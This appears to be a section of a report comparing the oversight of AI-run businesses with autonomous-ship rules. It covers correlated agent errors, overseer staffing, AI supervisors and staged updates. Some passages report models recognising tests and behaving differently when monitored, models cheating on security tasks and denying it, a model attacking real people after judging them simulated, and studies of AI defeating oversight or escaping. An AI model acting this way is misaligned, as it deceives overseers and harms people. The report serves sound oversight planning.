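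### Agents that fail together

The IMO asks companies to plan for events that affect several of a ship's systems at once, and to protect against them mainly with independent safeguards. Different ships mostly fail separately, although storms, network failures and shared software can affect several at once. Agents built on the same model have far more in common than ships do.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small AI model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They calculated how many independent forecasters N such agents are worth:

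effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents this gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1 / ρ. By this formula, the example firm's 200 agents would also give about 1.4, so their agreement on a price would be weak evidence that the price is right.

Combining different model families raised the figure for ten agents to about 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised it from about 1.6 to 2.1. The questions were about popular misconceptions, so shared errors may have been more common than they would be in purchasing.

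Buying a second model from another developer may help less than a firm expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by patterns in their text in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

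Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such findings depend on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. For instance, if some questions are hard for every model, some agreement on wrong answers is unsurprising. This matters when a firm chooses a second model, because changing suppliers will not make a hard question easy. It matters less for staffing, because the overseers have the same number of cases to handle whatever the reason for the shared failure.

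The firm can reduce the number of cases it has to handle at once by installing updates in stages. If an update goes wrong for one agent in ten, installing it on all 200 at once produces 20 cases, while installing it on ten agents first produces about one. The person in command should suspend that version everywhere as soon as two agents show the same new fault.

### No collision rules for business

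Autonomous ships have to follow the same international collision regulations as other ships. If two power-driven vessels meet head-on, for example, each should turn to starboard. An overseer, an investigator or a court can check what the ship did against the rule.

Pricing a 40-euro brake disc at 4 euros is clearly a mistake. It is harder to judge whether an agent should offer the disc for 34 euros to win a chain of garages as a customer. Two experienced buyers may disagree, and the next six months of sales may not show who was right.

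Running a ship also takes some judgement, because the collision regulations let a ship depart from them to avoid immediate danger. And much of a firm's work has a right answer, such as whether an invoice matches a delivery. The firm can separate the functions that have right answers from those that need judgement, then have overseers check the first group against written rules and a named person decide the rest.

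In many of those other cases, the overseer will need to explain something rather than take over the work. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who work with AI agents recalled the worst difficulty in each of 588 tasks. They most often resolved it by adding context or clarifying what they wanted (35.2%), or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They took over the work in only 0.7%. These are people's memories of their own projects rather than records from a firm's night shift, but they suggest that a firm needs overseers who know what the owners want.

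A lack of clear standards also limits what the firm can test with planted faults, because it can only plant faults that everyone would recognise as wrong. For matters of judgement, it could have two overseers separately decide the same 50 past cases. If they agree on only 30, the firm needs a clearer policy rather than a third overseer, who would probably just add another opinion.

The IMO can also require an autonomous ship to be as safe as a conventional one. A firm has no such benchmark unless it recorded how often its own staff made pricing and payment errors before the agents took over. It should record these error rates while people still do the work.

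### Overseers without a profession

A shipping company that needs a remote operator can recruit from a profession with certificates, a shared vocabulary and a long record of published accident investigations. Almost nobody has years of experience overseeing an AI-run firm.

Firms are better off than this suggests, because buying and bookkeeping are old trades and only the combination with AI agents is new. Overseers also gain experience quickly. At the example firm, two overseers share four exceptions and approvals an hour, so each handles about 3,000 a year. But they see few ordinary purchases, and someone who has never bought brake discs may not know what an ordinary one looks like.

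This will get worse as the people who did the work before the agents took over retire. The same could happen to remote operators if fewer jobs at sea remain. If each overseer at the example firm spent one day a month buying parts without the agents' help, the firm would need about 0.7 of an extra employee. That salary would be a small expense compared with having nobody who can run the reduced service when the agents fail.

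### Software that can recognise a test

A navigation system can be wrong, and its maker can exaggerate how well it works, but the system has no reason to mislead its operator. IMO's approval process relies on this, because a company tests a ship for a limited time and the Administration then has to assume the ship will behave the same way at sea.

AI models can sometimes recognise a test and act differently in it. Even without a secret plan, a model that training rewards for being careful in situations that look like tests may learn to be careful only there. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software recognised a laboratory test, though engineers had programmed them to do so.

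The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI describes the amount of cheating it detected as a lower bound.

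Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tried to attack real people. In reruns of the situation, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated.

It can be hard to know why a newer model does better in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A wholesaler that wants to cut staff after a good test result faces the same question with far less expertise.

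None of this shows that pricing agents will deceive anyone. Difficult security tests give models more opportunity to cheat than pricing brake discs does, and most of the example firm's errors will probably be ordinary mistakes. People also behave differently under inspection, and the independent records and unannounced checks used for ships' crews can help with agents too.

Planted faults remain useful because they test the overseers. Tests of the agents are weaker evidence. The firm should therefore check months of ordinary work against bank and warehouse records before reducing staff.

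Checking the agent's report against another source also makes each case slower to handle. If the check adds three minutes per case at the example firm, 12 minutes become 15. One overseer could then no longer keep up, and with two the average wait would rise from 2.3 minutes to 5. If an agent's report contradicts the bank's, the case should go straight to the person in command, even if the sum is small, because a false report casts doubt on everything else the agent has reported.

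### Using AI to supervise AI

An AI supervisor could check all 2,400 decisions that the example firm's agents make in an hour, while the people overseeing the firm can only sample them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that AI overseers caught more than 99% of planted errors when they were shown a review that exposed the error. But with some models, false alarms increased when the overseer was also shown a more detailed record of how the work had been done.

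*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervision in the simulated back office of an online retailer, a setting close to the example firm. Small AI models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A supervising model watched 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. It could replace one irreversible action per run, such as a refund or an email, just before it happened. Canale and Soulis then restored the records to that moment and let the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times without it.

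| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in (of 62) | Rise in success rate on failing runs | False alarms (of 25 good runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but many of those runs still failed. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them, so a firm shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it writes incident reports. Sol often intervened early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake after reading it.

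DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, did about as well as the leader, which suggests that a cheap supervisor can help with ordinary mistakes. The outlook is worse if the stronger system tries to get past its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven.

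Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the AI being overseen is 400 points above its overseer in general ability, allowing for a chain of models in which each checks a slightly stronger one. They estimated 51.7% for judging a debate, but only 13.5% for finding a hidden culprit in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a deliberate flaw in a program, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape. These first measurements are not forecasts, because the models are now old and the games are artificial.

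AI supervision lets people check far more work when agents make visible mistakes. When an agent conceals something, or the supervisor has the same blind spot as the agent, the firm still has the original problem and must also decide whether to trust the supervisor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

A person who relies on the AI supervisor may not catch the errors it misses. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but did not significantly improve it on questions the AI had answered wrongly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that AI assistance has to make errors easier to detect, because otherwise people may repeat them. So the supervisor should show the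 human overseer the supplier's invoice as well as its own opinion of the price.

It also matters that overseers are independent of the agents they supervise. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseer agents, modelled on market regulators, that gain nothing from the task they supervise and can slow the other agents down or call a person. The example firm could use a model from another developer for this, but should keep the simple program that compares prices with invoices. The program can't evaluate a contract, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake as a language model.

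An AI supervisor could increase the number of people on duty. Suppose the agents finish 100 tasks an hour and nearly all go well. At the lowest false alarm rate in the table, 1 in 25, overseers would get about four false alarms an hour. If each took as long as an ordinary case, the workload would double and the firm would need a third overseer. At the highest rate, overseers would get 32 false alarms an hour. The firm could instead let the supervisor correct routine actions itself, since its unnecessary interventions did almost no harm in the simulation. The overseers should then draw their random samples from the decisions the supervisor let through, because nobody else will check those.

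### Where firms have the advantage

A firm can record nearly everything its agents read and do. Canale and Soulis could replay a failed run with only one action changed, which nobody can do with a storm at sea. The example firm can't reproduce its customers' behavior, but it can rerun the night of the pricing error on the recorded data and see whether a tighter limit would have prevented the error. A complete log takes time to read, though. It also contains personal data, so the firm should remove customers' names from the records it keeps for years.

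Many business actions can also wait. Suppose half of the example firm's night cases are large orders or refunds that the agents can hold until morning. A single night overseer would then get two cases an hour and open them after 8 minutes on average, instead of 48. With two overseers for 12 hours by day and one for 12 hours at night, the firm would need about 8.5 employees instead of 11.3. The held cases would raise the day shift's load to six cases an hour and its average wait from 2.3 minutes to about 7. One person would be alone on watch at night, which has gone badly on many ships, so the firm would need a watch alarm and someone on call.

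A firm can also slow down more safely than most ships, which need some speed to steer and can drift aground without it. If the example firm ran its agents at a twentieth of their normal speed after a serious fault, the agents would make 120 decisions an hour. Two overseers could read every decision, though they would have no time for anything else, and customers would wait longer for their parts.

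The firm loses much of this advantage if its agents control machinery, or if the other party won't undo a deal. A supplier that has already cut 500 brake discs to order has little reason to take them back. The firm should negotiate cancellation terms before it lets an agent place such an order.
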